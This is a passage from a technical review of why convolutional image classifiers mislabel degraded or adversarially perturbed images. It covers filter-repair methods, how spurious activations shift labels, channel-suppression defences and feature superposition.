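The difference must come from the shape of the noise, not its size. The random noise moved every value by the full 12, which gives the largest L2 norm possible under this limit, so the Gabor patterns were no larger by either norm. VGG-19 was less sensitive than ResNet-50 to random noise but more sensitive to Gabor noise, so robustness to one does not predict robustness to the other. The effect also varied widely between photographs. Random noise practically never changed VGG-19's label for at least half of them, while for a quarter, 90 per cent or more of the Gabor patterns changed it.

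Gabor noise falls between ordinary degradations and adversarial perturbations, because cameras rarely produce it and Co and colleagues generated it without using any network's weights. The ten patterns that worked best on VGG-19 changed about 70 per cent of its labels and were also more effective than most patterns on the other two networks. Co and colleagues suspect that the patterns exploit features that early filters have learned. The comparison of labels makes this plausible, but testing it directly would require recording the activations inside the networks.

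### Restoring one filter at a time

A filter's frequency response describes which frequencies it lets through, but not how much this matters for the label. *DeepCorrect* (Borkar and Karam, 2017) measured this effect for every convolutional filter in AlexNet and ResNet-18. It used two ordinary degradations at six levels each, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 100 and Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 1 to 6 pixels. AlexNet's accuracy fell from 56.9 per cent on clean images to an average of 23.1 per cent under blur and 23.8 per cent under noise.

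Their method needs a clean and a degraded copy of each image. The network processes both, and the experimenters save the feature maps from the clean run. They then process the degraded copy again, but overwrite the feature map of a single filter with its clean version. The later layers continue from this mixture and produce a label. For filter j in layer i, the correction priority is

τ(i, j) = (accuracy with this filter's clean output restored) − (accuracy on the degraded images)

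A high value means that the filter's altered output causes the network to mislabel many images it would otherwise label correctly. Borkar and Karam calculated this value from 5,000 photographs, five per class, and ranked the filters in each layer. AlexNet has 1,376 convolutional filters, so one set of 5,000 degraded images requires almost 7 million predictions.

Restoring the top half of the filters in any one layer of AlexNet recovered a large part of the lost accuracy, and results for ResNet-18 were similar. This does not by itself prove that only some filters cause the loss, because clean feature maps from any half of a layer give the later layers much intact information.

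Some of AlexNet's 96 first-layer filters respond to edges and stripes in a particular direction, mostly regardless of colour, and others to blobs of particular colours. The half most affected by blur consisted mainly of edge and stripe filters, which makes sense because blur weakens contours but leaves areas of colour largely intact. The half most affected by noise was a mixture of both types, as expected, since noise disturbs both contours and colour.

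Borkar and Karam then attached small repair units to the highest-ranked filters. Each unit is a short stack of convolutional layers that takes in the filters' altered outputs and calculates a correction to add to them. They trained the units on clean and degraded images while keeping the original weights fixed. In AlexNet, the units covered 75 per cent of the filters in the first two layers and 50 per cent in the other three. The alternative in the table is retraining the whole network on the same kinds of images.

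| Network and degradation | Original accuracy (%) | Whole network retrained (%) | Repair units (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, Gaussian blur | 23.1 | 46.0 | 50.7 |
| AlexNet, Gaussian noise | 23.8 | 48.9 | 50.9 |
| ResNet-18, Gaussian blur | 38.4 | 56.2 | 58.1 |
| ResNet-18, Gaussian noise | 32.6 | 59.7 | 60.6 |
| ResNet-18, motion blur | 44.4 | 62.0 | 65.0 |
| ResNet-18, defocus blur | 35.8 | 56.2 | 60.1 |
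| ResNet-18, camera shake | 47.5 | 60.4 | 63.5 |

The units for AlexNet have 2.8 million weights, compared with the 61 million that retraining adjusts. They roughly triple the computation per image, but a compressed version needs barely more computation than the original network and is less than one percentage point worse.

To test whether the ranking mattered, Borkar and Karam also attached units to the lowest-ranked filters. Units on the top half of a layer's filters did better than units on the bottom three quarters, even though the bottom set had more weights and a quarter of the layer's filters were in both sets. This is good evidence that some filters are damaged more than others, and it shows that the gain doesn't come only from the added weights.

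Removing noise from an image before classification can work almost as well as repairing filters. BM3D, a standard program for this, raised the unmodified AlexNet to 50.3 per cent, but it needs the noise level as an input, which the repair units do not. For blur, a comparable program called NCSR left AlexNet at 21.9 per cent, slightly worse than no treatment.

The repaired outputs were also useful for a different task. Borkar and Karam trained simple classifiers to recognise 397 types of scene from AlexNet's features. On noisy images, accuracy was 8.6 per cent with the original features, 16.2 per cent with features from the retrained network, and 29.4 per cent with features from the network with repair units. Accuracy on clean images was 31.0 per cent.

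### Retraining only the most affected filters

In *Improving Image Classification Robustness through Selective CNN-Filters Fine-Tuning*, Bianchi, Vendra and colleagues (2019) changed the affected filters instead of adding units behind them. They ranked filters by how much degrading the image changed their feature maps, not by the effect on accuracy. The earth mover's distance, their measure of this change, is the least work needed to turn the clean feature map into the degraded one if each is treated as a heap of earth. For each image, they gave 10 points to the filter whose feature map changed most, 9 to the next and so on down to 1, then ranked the filters by their totals. They retrained the top quarter of the filters in each chosen layer and left the others fixed.

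They tested two networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes), using ordinary noise and blur at three levels. Which approach worked best depended on the strength of the degradation and on how many degraded training images were available:

| Degradation | Result |
|---|---|
| Weak | Retraining gained only about 2 per cent, so it was hardly worthwhile |
| Moderate, few training images | Retraining the most affected quarter worked best |
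| Moderate, many training images | Retraining all filters in the chosen layers worked best |
| Strong | Retraining all filters worked best, or overtook the selective method with fewer images |

Retraining the most affected quarter of the filters always did better than retraining the least affected quarter. With few images, it also did better than retraining everything, probably because so few images can't reliably determine a large number of weights, and the network overfits.

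Noise and blur affected largely the same filters. In the first layer, the quarter of filters most affected by noise and the quarter most affected by blur had 6 of 8 filters in common in one network and 19 of 24 in the other, where chance would give about 2 and 6. In AlexNet, by contrast, noise had affected colour filters that blur mostly did not. This contrast may reflect differences in the measures as well as in the networks. A filter with large activations on most images can change more under any degradation, which could put it near the top of both of Bianchi and colleagues' lists even if its changes do little harm.

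### Robust pathways and their share in each layer

Yang and colleagues approach the problem from the other side, by looking for the filters that change least. They call the whole calculation from the image to one filter's feature map a pathway. For a clean image x and its degraded version h(x), with feature maps z and ẑ, they measure the distortion

D = ‖z − ẑ‖ / ‖x − h(x)‖

D is the change in the feature map relative to the change in the image. A pathway is robust at a threshold γ if its average D over many images is below γ. This definition does not depend on whether the pathway is useful, so a filter that hardly responds to anything would count as very robust.

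In a trained ResNet-18, the share of robust features was high in the first layer and fell steadily with depth for every type of degradation tested. Dodge and Karam likewise found that when VGG-16 was given blurred images, a small change in the first layer became a large one in the last. Yang and colleagues suggest that deeper features are more fragile because they depend on larger areas of the image.

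They then ranked the first-layer pathways by D and set the output of either the more robust or the less robust half to zero. To compare the two versions fairly, they trained a new final layer for each on clean images. The network that kept the more robust half had a smaller gap between clean and degraded accuracy for all 15 types of degradation in ImageNet-C. As in the comparison of AlexNet with ResNet-50, the smaller gap may partly reflect lower clean accuracy. Still, the test shows that the choice of first-layer filters affects how well the rest of the network processes degraded images.

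The training method Suppress and Diversify builds on this result. At several points early in training, it compares the first layer's feature maps for clean photographs with those for copies with altered contrast and added noise. It selects the version of the layer that scores best on this comparison and keeps the half of its filters whose maps are most alike for the clean and degraded photographs. It replaces the other half with rearranged copies of the kept filters, made by shuffling the colour channels and mirroring or transposing the grid of weights. The new first layer then stays fixed while the rest of the network trains as usual.

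| Network | mCE without the method | mCE with it | Clean accuracy without (%) | Clean accuracy with (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 72.4 | 75.7 | 74.5 |
| ResNet-50, newer recipe | 66.5 | 61.5 | 80.7 | 79.5 |
| ConvNeXt-base, newer recipe | 53.6 | 50.7 | 84.0 | 82.9 |
| MobileNetV2, newer recipe | 86.1 | 78.5 | 72.1 | 72.5 |

Three of these four networks lost about one percentage point of accuracy on clean images. Yang and colleagues recovered most of this loss for the standard ResNet-50 by also keeping the ordinary network and using it whenever the first layer's output was weak, which they take as a sign of a clean image. This raised clean accuracy to 75.6 per cent but requires storing two networks.

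The gains also varied by type of degradation. For ResNet-50 with the newer recipe, the corruption error fell from 80.7 to 54.7 for pixelation and from 67.5 to 57.0 for Gaussian noise, but rose from 48.8 to 52.5 for fog and from 46.4 to 50.2 for brightness. Saikia and colleagues' smoothing penalty had a similar pattern of gains and losses.

Tests with ResNet-18 leave some doubt about why the method works. Selecting the most robust version of the first layer raised accuracy on ImageNet-C only from 32.9 to 33.5 per cent, and adding the rearranged copies brought it to 34.8 per cent. Copies with a little random noise in their weights did almost as well as rearranged ones (35.3 against 35.6 per cent in a separate comparison), so the exact rearrangement seems to matter little. Eight runs that differed only in their random starting point all beat the ordinary network, but their results ranged from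 34.2 to 37.6 per cent, a wider spread than most of the differences between variants. The position in the network mattered more. When Yang and colleagues applied the method after the ninth stage instead of the first, accuracy on degraded images fell to 30.6 per cent, lower than the ordinary network's.

### Does a large change in a filter cause the error?

A filter's output can change a great deal without affecting the label, because later layers may give it little weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that noise raises one filter's activation by 2 and another's by 0.3, and that later layers multiply these changes by 0.01 and 1 when they calculate the margin, the difference between the two leading logits. The effects on the margin are then 0.02 and 0.3. A ranking by size of change, such as one based on the earth mover's distance or D, would put the first filter above the second, even though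 the second affects the margin more. Such rankings can be useful on average, as the retraining results show, but they don't prove that a particular filter caused a particular error.

The swap in DeepCorrect is a better test because it directly changes a filter's output. If restoring one filter's clean output also restores the correct label, the error depended on that filter's altered output. But because filters act together, swapping one at a time can give misleading results. If the clean margin is 1 and two filters each reduce it by 0.6, the margin becomes −0.2 and the label changes. Restoring either filter brings the margin back to 0.4, so each appears fully responsible. If each filter instead reduces the margin by 1.1, it becomes −1.2, and restoring one filter raises it only to −0.1. Neither filter then appears responsible, although together they caused the error.

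Swapping in the clean feature map also does not distinguish false responses from missing ones, because it both removes activations that noise added and restores activations that the degradation suppressed. A high correction priority under blur probably reflects mostly missing edges. Measuring the harm from spurious activations alone would require deleting the added activations without restoring the missing ones.

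Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks*, combine measurement with intervention in another way. They alter images in several respects at once and calculate what share of the variance in a unit's activation each kind of change explains. For one kind of change, such as blur, the share is

S = Var( average activation at a given strength of the change ) / Var( activation )

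They then disable the units that are most sensitive to a change and check whether the network's predictions shift towards the classes that its final layer had linked to that change. In AlexNet, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, the two analyses broadly agreed, which helps confirm that the sensitive units influence the label. But disabling a unit is cruder than restoring its clean output, because it removes the unit's correct responses along with its false ones.

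*How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) examined a ResNet-18 that classifies photographs of pets, and divided the 512 channels before the final step into those that count for the predicted class and those that count against it. In samples of 128 and 444 photographs, noise and blur strengthened the cancellation between the two groups' background signals, although degradation was initially expected to weaken it. About 83 per cent of the shift came from the signals pointing in more nearly opposite directions, and the other 17 per cent from their becoming more equal in size. How the earlier convolutional layers produce this shift is still unknown.

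## How false activations lead to a different label

Most of the evidence on how altered activations change a label comes from adversarial perturbations, which suit this research because they reliably change the label while barely changing the image. Researchers know less about how noise, blur and other ordinary degradations affect activations inside a network.

### Growth from layer to layer

An attack usually limits how far each pixel value may move, but no such limit applies to the activations in later layers, as Xie and colleagues point out. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, measured how the disturbance develops in Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. For a clean image x and an altered version x′, with f(x) for the activations in a given layer, they calculate

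E = ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖₁ / ‖f(x)‖₁

where the L1 norm ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values. If three activations change from 2, 0 and 1 to 1.5, 0.6 and 1.1, the changes add up to 1.2 and the clean values to 3, so E is 40 per cent. Liao and colleagues averaged this measure over 30 adversarial images in which no pixel value differed by more than 16 on a 256-level scale. The disturbance was small at the input and much larger at the top layer.

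Liao and colleagues trained a separate network to remove the perturbation from attacked images, pixel by pixel. It cut the average difference from the clean images by more than 60 per cent, yet Inception v3 labelled only 13.8 per cent of the restored images correctly, compared with 14.4 per cent of the untreated ones. The remaining perturbation grew from layer to layer, and at the top layer it was almost as large as in the untreated images.

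They then trained the restoring network to bring the logits, rather than the pixels, close to their clean values. Accuracy rose to 69.2 per cent, although the restored images now differed more from the clean photographs than the attacked ones did. The label therefore depends on how later layers respond to a change, and the size of the change in the pixels is a poor guide to that response.

The 69.2 per cent overstates the protection, because the attacks did not take the restoring network into account. Xie and colleagues later tested the system that had won Liao and colleagues a 2017 competition. Its accuracy was 0.04 per cent against the five best attack programs from that competition. The test allowed changes of up to 32 levels and counted an image as correct only if the system classified it correctly under all five attacks.

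Xie and colleagues attribute the wrong labels to the "hallucinated" activations they saw in feature maps, which can outweigh the activations from the real object. E is a partial measure of this feature noise. Dividing by the clean activations accounts for differences in overall activation size between layers, but E treats lost and added activations alike, so it does not measure spurious activations on their own.

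### A panda classified as a monkey

In *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2020) traced a single adversarial image through ResNet-101. The perturbation had changed the network's label from "panda" to "guenon", a kind of monkey. For the clean panda, the attacked panda and a photograph of a guenon, their program found a small set of feature maps that was enough to preserve the network's output. The attacked panda's set resembled the clean panda's in the early layers, but diverged from it in later layers and ended up close to the guenon's.

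An expert on adversarial attacks used the program to trace these differences to particular feature maps. One early map normally responds to boundaries between black and white, but in the attacked image it did not respond to the outline of an ear. A later map for black, round shapes, such as a panda's ears and eyes, then had no activation at that ear, so the network had less evidence for a panda.

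False evidence for a monkey appeared in the top right corner of the picture. A map for animal eyes responded to a small patch there, apparently because of the perturbation. In a later layer, a map for monkey faces responded to the same region, where a dark strip between two lighter patches resembles a nose and cheeks. The face map had not responded to this strip in the clean photograph. The expert concluded that the false eye made the difference, because its position relative to the strip matched the layout of a face. A map for monkeys in a still later layer then contributed more than any other map to the wrong label.

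The false face combined a spurious activation with a pattern that was actually in the picture. The expert found something similar in a photograph of a cannon that the network labelled "racket". The map for the cannon's wheel did not respond, but streaks on the ground activated a map for nets, and the gun mount activated a map for the throat of a racket. Both resemblances existed before the attack, and the perturbation strengthened the network's response to them.

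These accounts are plausible, but the expert chose both images and judged what each map represents by looking at it. The program estimates how much earlier maps contribute to a later one, but nobody deleted the false eye to check whether the monkey face would disappear.

This orderly progression may also be uncommon. Cao and colleagues looked for it in adversarial images from 100 classes, checking whether each attacked image moved steadily away from its original class and towards the new one over the last eight layers. When they compared each attacked image with the most similar image of the new class, only about 4 per cent met this condition. The test is strict, so the other images may have changed in a similar but less regular way.

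### Promotion and suppression

For one class to overtake another, the network needs more evidence for the new class, less evidence for the old one, or both. Let m be the clean margin between their logits, s the fall in the old class's logit and p the rise in the new class's. The new class overtakes the old one when

s + p > m

A single false activation can contribute to both s and p. For each class, the last layer of a ResNet multiplies every channel's average activation by a weight specific to that class and adds up the results. Suppose a channel for monkey faces has a weight of 0.4 for "guenon" and −0.1 for "panda". If a false activation raises the channel's average by 2, the guenon's logit rises by 0.8 and the panda's falls by 0.2, so the margin shrinks by 1.

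Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, measured the two effects for different parts of a perturbation. They divided each image into squares of 13 × 13 pixels, removed the perturbation from one square at a time and recorded how much the old class's logit recovered and how much the new class's logit fell. The ratio

r = log₂( fall in new class's logit / recovery of old class's logit )

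is above 1 if the square mainly promotes the new class and below −1 if it mainly suppresses the old one. If removing the perturbation from a square lowers the new logit by 0.4 and raises the old one by 0.1, r is log₂ 4 = 2, so the square mainly promotes.

An attack caused the network to label a photograph of a Japanese spaniel "bullfrog". The suppressing squares lay on the dog's face, and the promoting squares lay on the regions that supported the new label. In an image of a badger labelled "computer", most squares promoted the new class.

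Xu and colleagues also confined perturbations to the region that mattered most for the original class. When they did this to change an image's label from "flatworm" to "knot", the largest change in any square rose from an L2 norm of 0.25 to 1.2. The smaller area alone probably does not explain the increase, since confining perturbations to the squares with the greatest combined effect did not require larger changes. Suppressing the original class by itself therefore seems an inefficient way to produce a particular wrong label. It may be enough when any wrong label will do, because several classes often have logits close to the highest one.

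The same two effects appeared inside ResNet-152. To find out what its channels represent, Xu and colleagues used images with labels marking the pixels of each object, part, material or colour. When an attack changed "table lamp" to "studio couch", late channels for lamps responded less and those for sofas responded more. When another attack changed "airliner" to "seashore", airplane channels weakened and beach channels strengthened, but an early channel for blue, which fits both the sky and the sea, was unaffected.

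These channel labels are based on a measured match between where a channel activates strongly and where a concept appears, but the match can be loose. Xu and colleagues counted a channel as a detector of a concept if the overlap between the area of its strongest activations and the area showing the concept was more than 4 per cent of the total area the two covered.

### Channels that count against the true class

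In *CIFS*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) study whole channels instead of individual regions. They define a channel's relevance to a class as the rate at which the class's logit changes with the channel's activation. For the 512 channels before the last layer of ResNet-18, the relevance is the channel's weight for that class. Increasing a channel's activation raises the class's logit if this weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative.

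On clean CIFAR-10 images, the most active channels were mainly those that supported the true class. On adversarial images, the channels that counted against that class became too active, and the network labelled none of the images correctly. Yan (2022) notes in *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms* that the supporting channels also became too weak. In Xu and colleagues' terms, both changes suppress the true class, and they promote another class if the channels' weights favour it.

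Adversarial training brought the two activation patterns closer together and raised accuracy under attack to 46.6 per cent. Even then, about 150 channels that counted against the true class were much more active on attacked images than on clean ones. Accuracy also varied widely between classes, from 16.7 per cent for cats to 69.0 per cent for automobiles. For automobiles, but not for cats, the most active channels tended to be the most relevant.

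Relevance measures a channel's effect on a logit, not what the channel represents. A channel that lowers the "automobile" logit might be responding to an animal that really is standing beside the car. The excess activity is therefore evidence of harmful activations, but some of them may not be spurious.

### From correlation to cause

Coppola and Lee (2024) argue in *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations* that measuring how strongly channels react to an attack shows only a correlation. They therefore changed only selected channels.

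Coppola and Lee's method reverses the swap in DeepCorrect, which put clean feature maps into the network as it processed a degraded image. They ran a correctly labelled clean image through the first layer, replaced a few of its feature maps with those from an attacked copy, and ran the rest of the network on this mixture. For CIFAR-10 they used ResNet-20, whose first layer has 16 channels, and tried every possible combination of channels. For sets of three channels, there are 560 combinations.

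| Images and network | Channels replaced | Largest fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 1 of 16 | 19 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 3 of 16 | 98 |
| Imagenette (a small selection from ImageNet), EfficientNetV2 | 4 of 32 | More than 50 |

Most other groups of three channels had little effect on ResNet-20. Altering a few feature maps in the first layer can therefore make the whole network fail, even when the layer's other maps are intact.

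This result depends on the attack. The figures in the table come from Auto-PGD, a strong attack that changes every pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. With two other attacks, including Carlini and Wagner's, accuracy collapsed only when almost all 16 channels came from the attacked image. The ranking of channel groups by their effect on the logits was still very similar for all three attacks.

Channels whose filters had a larger L2 norm tended to do more damage. Coppola and Lee suggest that larger weights amplify the perturbation more. This evidence is again correlational, since they did not shrink any filters to test the idea. The same norm determines how much random pixel noise changes a filter's weighted sum, as in the calculation for the Sobel filter. These filters may therefore also be sensitive to ordinary noise, but Coppola and Lee tested only adversarial perturbations.

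Attacked feature maps can be swapped into a clean image's computation to find which changes are sufficient to cause an error, and clean maps can be restored in an attacked image's computation to find which changes the error depends on. Both procedures mix feature maps in ways that might never arise from a real image, which could make the later layers behave unusually.

### Ordinary noise and blur

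Liao and colleagues also measured the effect of Gaussian noise on Inception v3 and found that it disturbed the top layer's activations much less than the adversarial perturbations did. Random noise seems to lose much of its influence as it passes through the network, whereas an attacker chooses a perturbation that retains its influence. However, an average over images can hide exceptions, such as images with a small margin.

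In Dodge and Karam's example, ordinary noise set off many activations in VGG-16's first layer. Xie and colleagues' suggestion that feature noise appears only with adversarial images is therefore too strong, but it may be closer to the truth for late layers, where a disturbance can change activations without adding new ones across the background.

Blur probably works more by suppressing activations, since it removes weak edges and fine detail. Cao and colleagues traced the panda's change of label through particular feature maps, but nobody has done this for the blurred cat that was classified as a "toy poodle".

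The best causal evidence for ordinary degradations comes from DeepCorrect, which recovered much of the accuracy lost to noise and blur by restoring clean filter outputs. Altered activations therefore cause errors on such images, but it is not yet known how many of these errors are due to spurious activations and how many to missing ones.

### Attempts to weaken false activations

If false activations cause errors, removing them should help. Xie and colleagues built blocks for this purpose into ResNet-152. In their best version, each block replaces the activations at position i with a weighted average over all positions j:

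yᵢ = (1/C) Σⱼ w(xᵢ, xⱼ) xⱼ

The weight w is larger for positions with similar features, and C makes the weights add up to 1. Isolated noise tends to average out, while patterns that recur in the image remain. The block then passes the result through a 1 × 1 convolution and adds the output to the original activations to preserve useful detail.

Xie and colleagues trained the network with four such blocks on adversarial images. Under a 10-step attack, accuracy rose from 52.5 per cent without the blocks to 55.7 per cent with them. The gain was similar under a 2,000-step attack, where accuracy rose from 39.2 to 42.6 per cent. Blocks with the same 1 × 1 convolution but no averaging did worse, which suggests that the averaging helps. But each attack aimed for one randomly chosen wrong class, which is easier to withstand than an attack that accepts any wrong label. Without adversarial training,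 the blocks changed accuracy on clean images by no more than about 0.2 percentage points.

A simpler remedy is to blur the feature maps. Raju and Lipasti (2019), in *BlurNet*, tested this on stop signs with black and white stickers designed to mislead a small road-sign network. Unlike most adversarial perturbations, the stickers are plainly visible, and they cause spikes in the first layer's feature maps where they appear. Averaging each map over 5 × 5 windows reduced the attack's success rate from 90 to 17.5 per cent, but accuracy on clean signs fell from 100 to 87.5 per cent. Applying the same blur to the image instead reduced the success rate only to 67.5 per cent. None of these filters protected the network when an attack could alter every pixel, because the false activations were then no longer isolated spikes.

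#### Suppressing whole channels

Channel-wise activation suppression (CAS) adds small classifiers inside the network. Each makes a provisional prediction, and CAS scales every channel according to its importance for that prediction. Yan and colleagues tested CAS on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 images. When a 100-step attack targeted only the network's final output, accuracy was 88.2 per cent, higher than the 86.7 per cent on clean images, so the attack was clearly not finding the harmful perturbations. When the attack targeted the first added classifier instead, accuracy fell to 43.2 per cent, below the 44.7 per cent of the same network without CAS.

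CIFS, the method that Yan and colleagues proposed, also starts from a provisional prediction, but uses the two highest-scoring classes. Under a 20-step attack, the true class was among the top two for 71.7 per cent of images and in first place for only 46.6 per cent. CIFS calculates each channel's relevance g to the sum of the two logits and multiplies channel i by

mᵢ = exp(gᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ)

Channels with low or negative relevance contribute little to later layers. Accuracy under the 100-step attack rose from 44.7 to 48.7 per cent, even though the attacks could also target the provisional classifiers.

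Much of this gain depended on when during training Yan and colleagues compared the networks. The ordinary network lost robustness late in training as it overfitted to the training images, while the CIFS version lost hardly any. At their best stages, the ordinary network scored 49.5 per cent and the CIFS version 49.8 per cent. For a wider network, CIFS lowered the best score from 54.2 to 52.0 per cent.

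Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, compared CAS, CIFS and several later methods under AutoAttack, a combination of attacks that researchers widely regard as the most reliable test of robustness. They also proposed A3, which reduces every channel's activation by an amount that depends on a learned mask. During training, A3 also produces a version with amplified activations, and the network learns to make fewer errors with the reduced activations than with the amplified ones. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks.

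| Method | Clean images (%) | 20-step attack (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 85.0 | 49.1 | 44.3 |
| With CAS | 82.5 | 50.0 | 43.4 |
| With CIFS | 80.6 | 51.3 | 43.7 |
| With A3 | 84.4 | 58.7 | 47.3 |

CAS and CIFS both improved accuracy under the weaker attack and reduced it under AutoAttack. Gonçalves and colleagues ran the same comparison with three image datasets, two networks and three kinds of adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, both methods scored below the unmodified network in all 18 combinations. Yan and colleagues had found that CIFS gained 2.2 percentage points when they ran two of AutoAttack's component attacks on 2,000 images. The newer result is more convincing because it is consistent across all the combinations.

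A3 kept a gain of 3 percentage points under AutoAttack, but the network still scored 46.7 per cent when Gonçalves and colleagues switched the module off after training. Most of the gain therefore came from how A3 changed the network during training. Reducing the activations during classification added only about half a percentage point.

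## Why unrelated features respond to the same input

In the attacked picture of the panda, one feature map responded as if to an eye and another as if to a monkey's face, in a corner that contained neither. One explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The features then share activations, so a change in one feature alters the readings of others. Most of the evidence linking superposition to wrong labels concerns adversarial perturbations, and much of it comes from networks far smaller than an image classifier.

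### More features than dimensions

At each position in an image, a convolutional layer outputs one activation per channel. Together these activations form a vector h with as many dimensions as the layer has channels. If every channel represented one feature, a layer with 512 channels could represent 512 features. But a feature can also be a direction across many channels, that is, a particular pattern of activations. With aᵢ for the strength of feature i and vᵢ for its direction, which has length 1,

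h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

The overlap of two features is the dot product of their directions. It is 0 if they are at right angles, 1 if they are the same and −1 if they are opposite. A space with n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles to one another, so any further feature must overlap at least one other.

A layer can tolerate such overlaps if few features are active at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a review by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the example of three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, where each pair overlaps by −0.5. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, which makes all three correct. But if all three features are present with equal strength, their vectors cancel and h is zero, just as it is when none are present, so no later layer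 can distinguish the two cases.

The benefit of sharing a dimension between features therefore depends on how rare the features are. Suppose one dimension represents one feature with positive values and another with negative values, and each feature is independently present in 5 per cent of images. The readings are wrong only when both are present, which happens in 0.25 per cent of images. A layer that represented only one of the features would miss the other in 5 per cent of images.

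With more dimensions, the overlaps can be much smaller. For d directions in m dimensions, the Welch bound states that at least one pair must have an overlap of size

√( (d − m) / (m(d − 1)) )

or more. ResNet-18 calculates 1,000 ImageNet logits from 512 channels, which gives a minimum of only 0.03. ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels at this point, so its class directions need not overlap at all, although the layer may represent many features besides the classes.

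A channel can respond to two unrelated features without superposition. For example, features with the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) both activate the first channel, but they are at right angles, so a later layer can measure each without any effect from the other.

### Interference and the role of the bias

A later layer can read feature j by using its direction as weights:

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σᵢ aᵢ (vᵢ·vⱼ)

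where the sum runs over all features other than j. The first term is the feature's own activation and the second is interference. If another feature has strength 1 and overlaps with the target by 0.1, it adds 0.1 to the target's reading.

A negative bias can hide this interference. With a bias of −0.2, the reading of 0.1 becomes −0.1, and ReLU turns it into 0. But the bias also weakens correct readings, so a target present with strength 1 now gives only 0.8. If three such features are present, their interference adds up to 0.3, and the target still has a spurious activation of 0.1 after the bias is applied.

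Now suppose a hundred features each overlap with the target by 0.1, the target's bias is −0.5, and a perturbation raises each of the hundred by 0.1. Each contributes 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to the target's reading, and together they add 1.0. With the bias included, the target's activation is 0.5, although none of the hundred features changed by more than 0.1.

If the hundred changes have the same size but random signs, they mostly cancel. The typical size of their sum grows with the square root of their number, so it is √100 × 0.01 = 0.1. Fewer than one random pattern in a million would exceed the bias. The random changes are as large as the aligned ones by either norm, but their effect is typically ten times smaller. An attacker can calculate which signs make the changes add up.

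This comparison assumes equal changes to the features, but an attack changes pixels. The real difference may be smaller, because the hundred features are computed from the same pixels and an attack cannot adjust them independently. Or it may be larger, because random pixel noise usually changes the features less than a perturbation designed to change them.

Blur, fog and compression fall between the two cases because they are not designed to affect a particular target, but they do not change features independently either. Blur, for example, weakens most features of fine detail together. The effects on a target largely cancel if some of these features overlap with it positively and others negatively, but they add up if most of the overlaps have the same sign, and will do so again in similar pictures.

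By the same arithmetic, blur could create a spurious activation by removing correct ones. Suppose coarse features add 0.6 to a target's reading and fine features subtract 0.5 in the clean picture. The remaining 0.1 is too small to overcome the bias of −0.5, so the target stays inactive. If blur removes the fine features, the reading rises to 0.6 and the target has a small activation. This follows from the formula but still needs testing in a real classifier.

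### Superposition in artificial networks

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave the theory its present form in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and rebuild the list. With five features and two dimensions, the network kept only the two most important features if all five were usually present. When features were rare, it represented more of them in overlapping directions. According to Shi and colleagues, the same work found that vulnerability to worst-case perturbations more than tripled as superposition formed.

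Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended these experiments. Their networks compress 100 features into 20 units and rebuild them as

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where column i of W is the direction of feature i. If all 100 directions had length 1, at least one pair would have to overlap by 0.20 or more. To vary the amount of superposition, Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks on data in which each feature was present between 100 and 10 per cent of the time. They measured superposition by adding up the squared weights and dividing by the number of units, which roughly counts the features represented per dimension.

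The networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to perturbations a tenth as long as the input, but vulnerability dipped where the features formed opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis then retrained the networks on an equal mixture of clean and adversarial inputs. For data of the same sparsity, this adversarial training lowered both the vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. In a pair of networks they examined more closely, the average overlap was about twice as large without adversarial training as with it.

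In these networks, changing either superposition or robustness changes the other. But the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their amount of superposition. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement of the overlaps matters as well as their number. The networks don't assign classes, so "vulnerable" here means that the rebuilt list becomes less accurate, not that a label changes.

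### Predicting a perturbation from the overlaps

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) used an artificial classification task. Each input lists the evidence for k classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence, so they could check that a perturbation had changed the network's answer without changing the correct one. The network compresses the input x into m numbers, h = Ex, and calculates the logit of class c as w_c·h.

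A perturbation δ changes h by Eδ. For an attack that aims to change the label from class s to class t, the difference between the two logits changes by

(w_t − w_s)·Eδ = δ·Eᵀ(w_t − w_s)

For a given L2 norm of δ, this product is largest when δ points in the same direction as Eᵀ(w_t − w_s). The best attack therefore changes each input value in proportion to the dot product of w_t − w_s and that input's direction, which is a column of E.

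The best attack can also change the evidence for a class other than its source and target. Suppose the inputs and logits of each class share one direction, which is (1, 0) for class 1, (0, 1) for class 2 and (0.71, −0.71) for class 3. For an attack from class 1 to class 2, the difference w_t − w_s is (−1, 1), and its overlaps with the three directions are −1, 1 and −1.4, so the attack changes the evidence for class 3 the most. If the direction of class 3 were (0.71, 0.71), the overlap would be 0 and the attack would not change that evidence.

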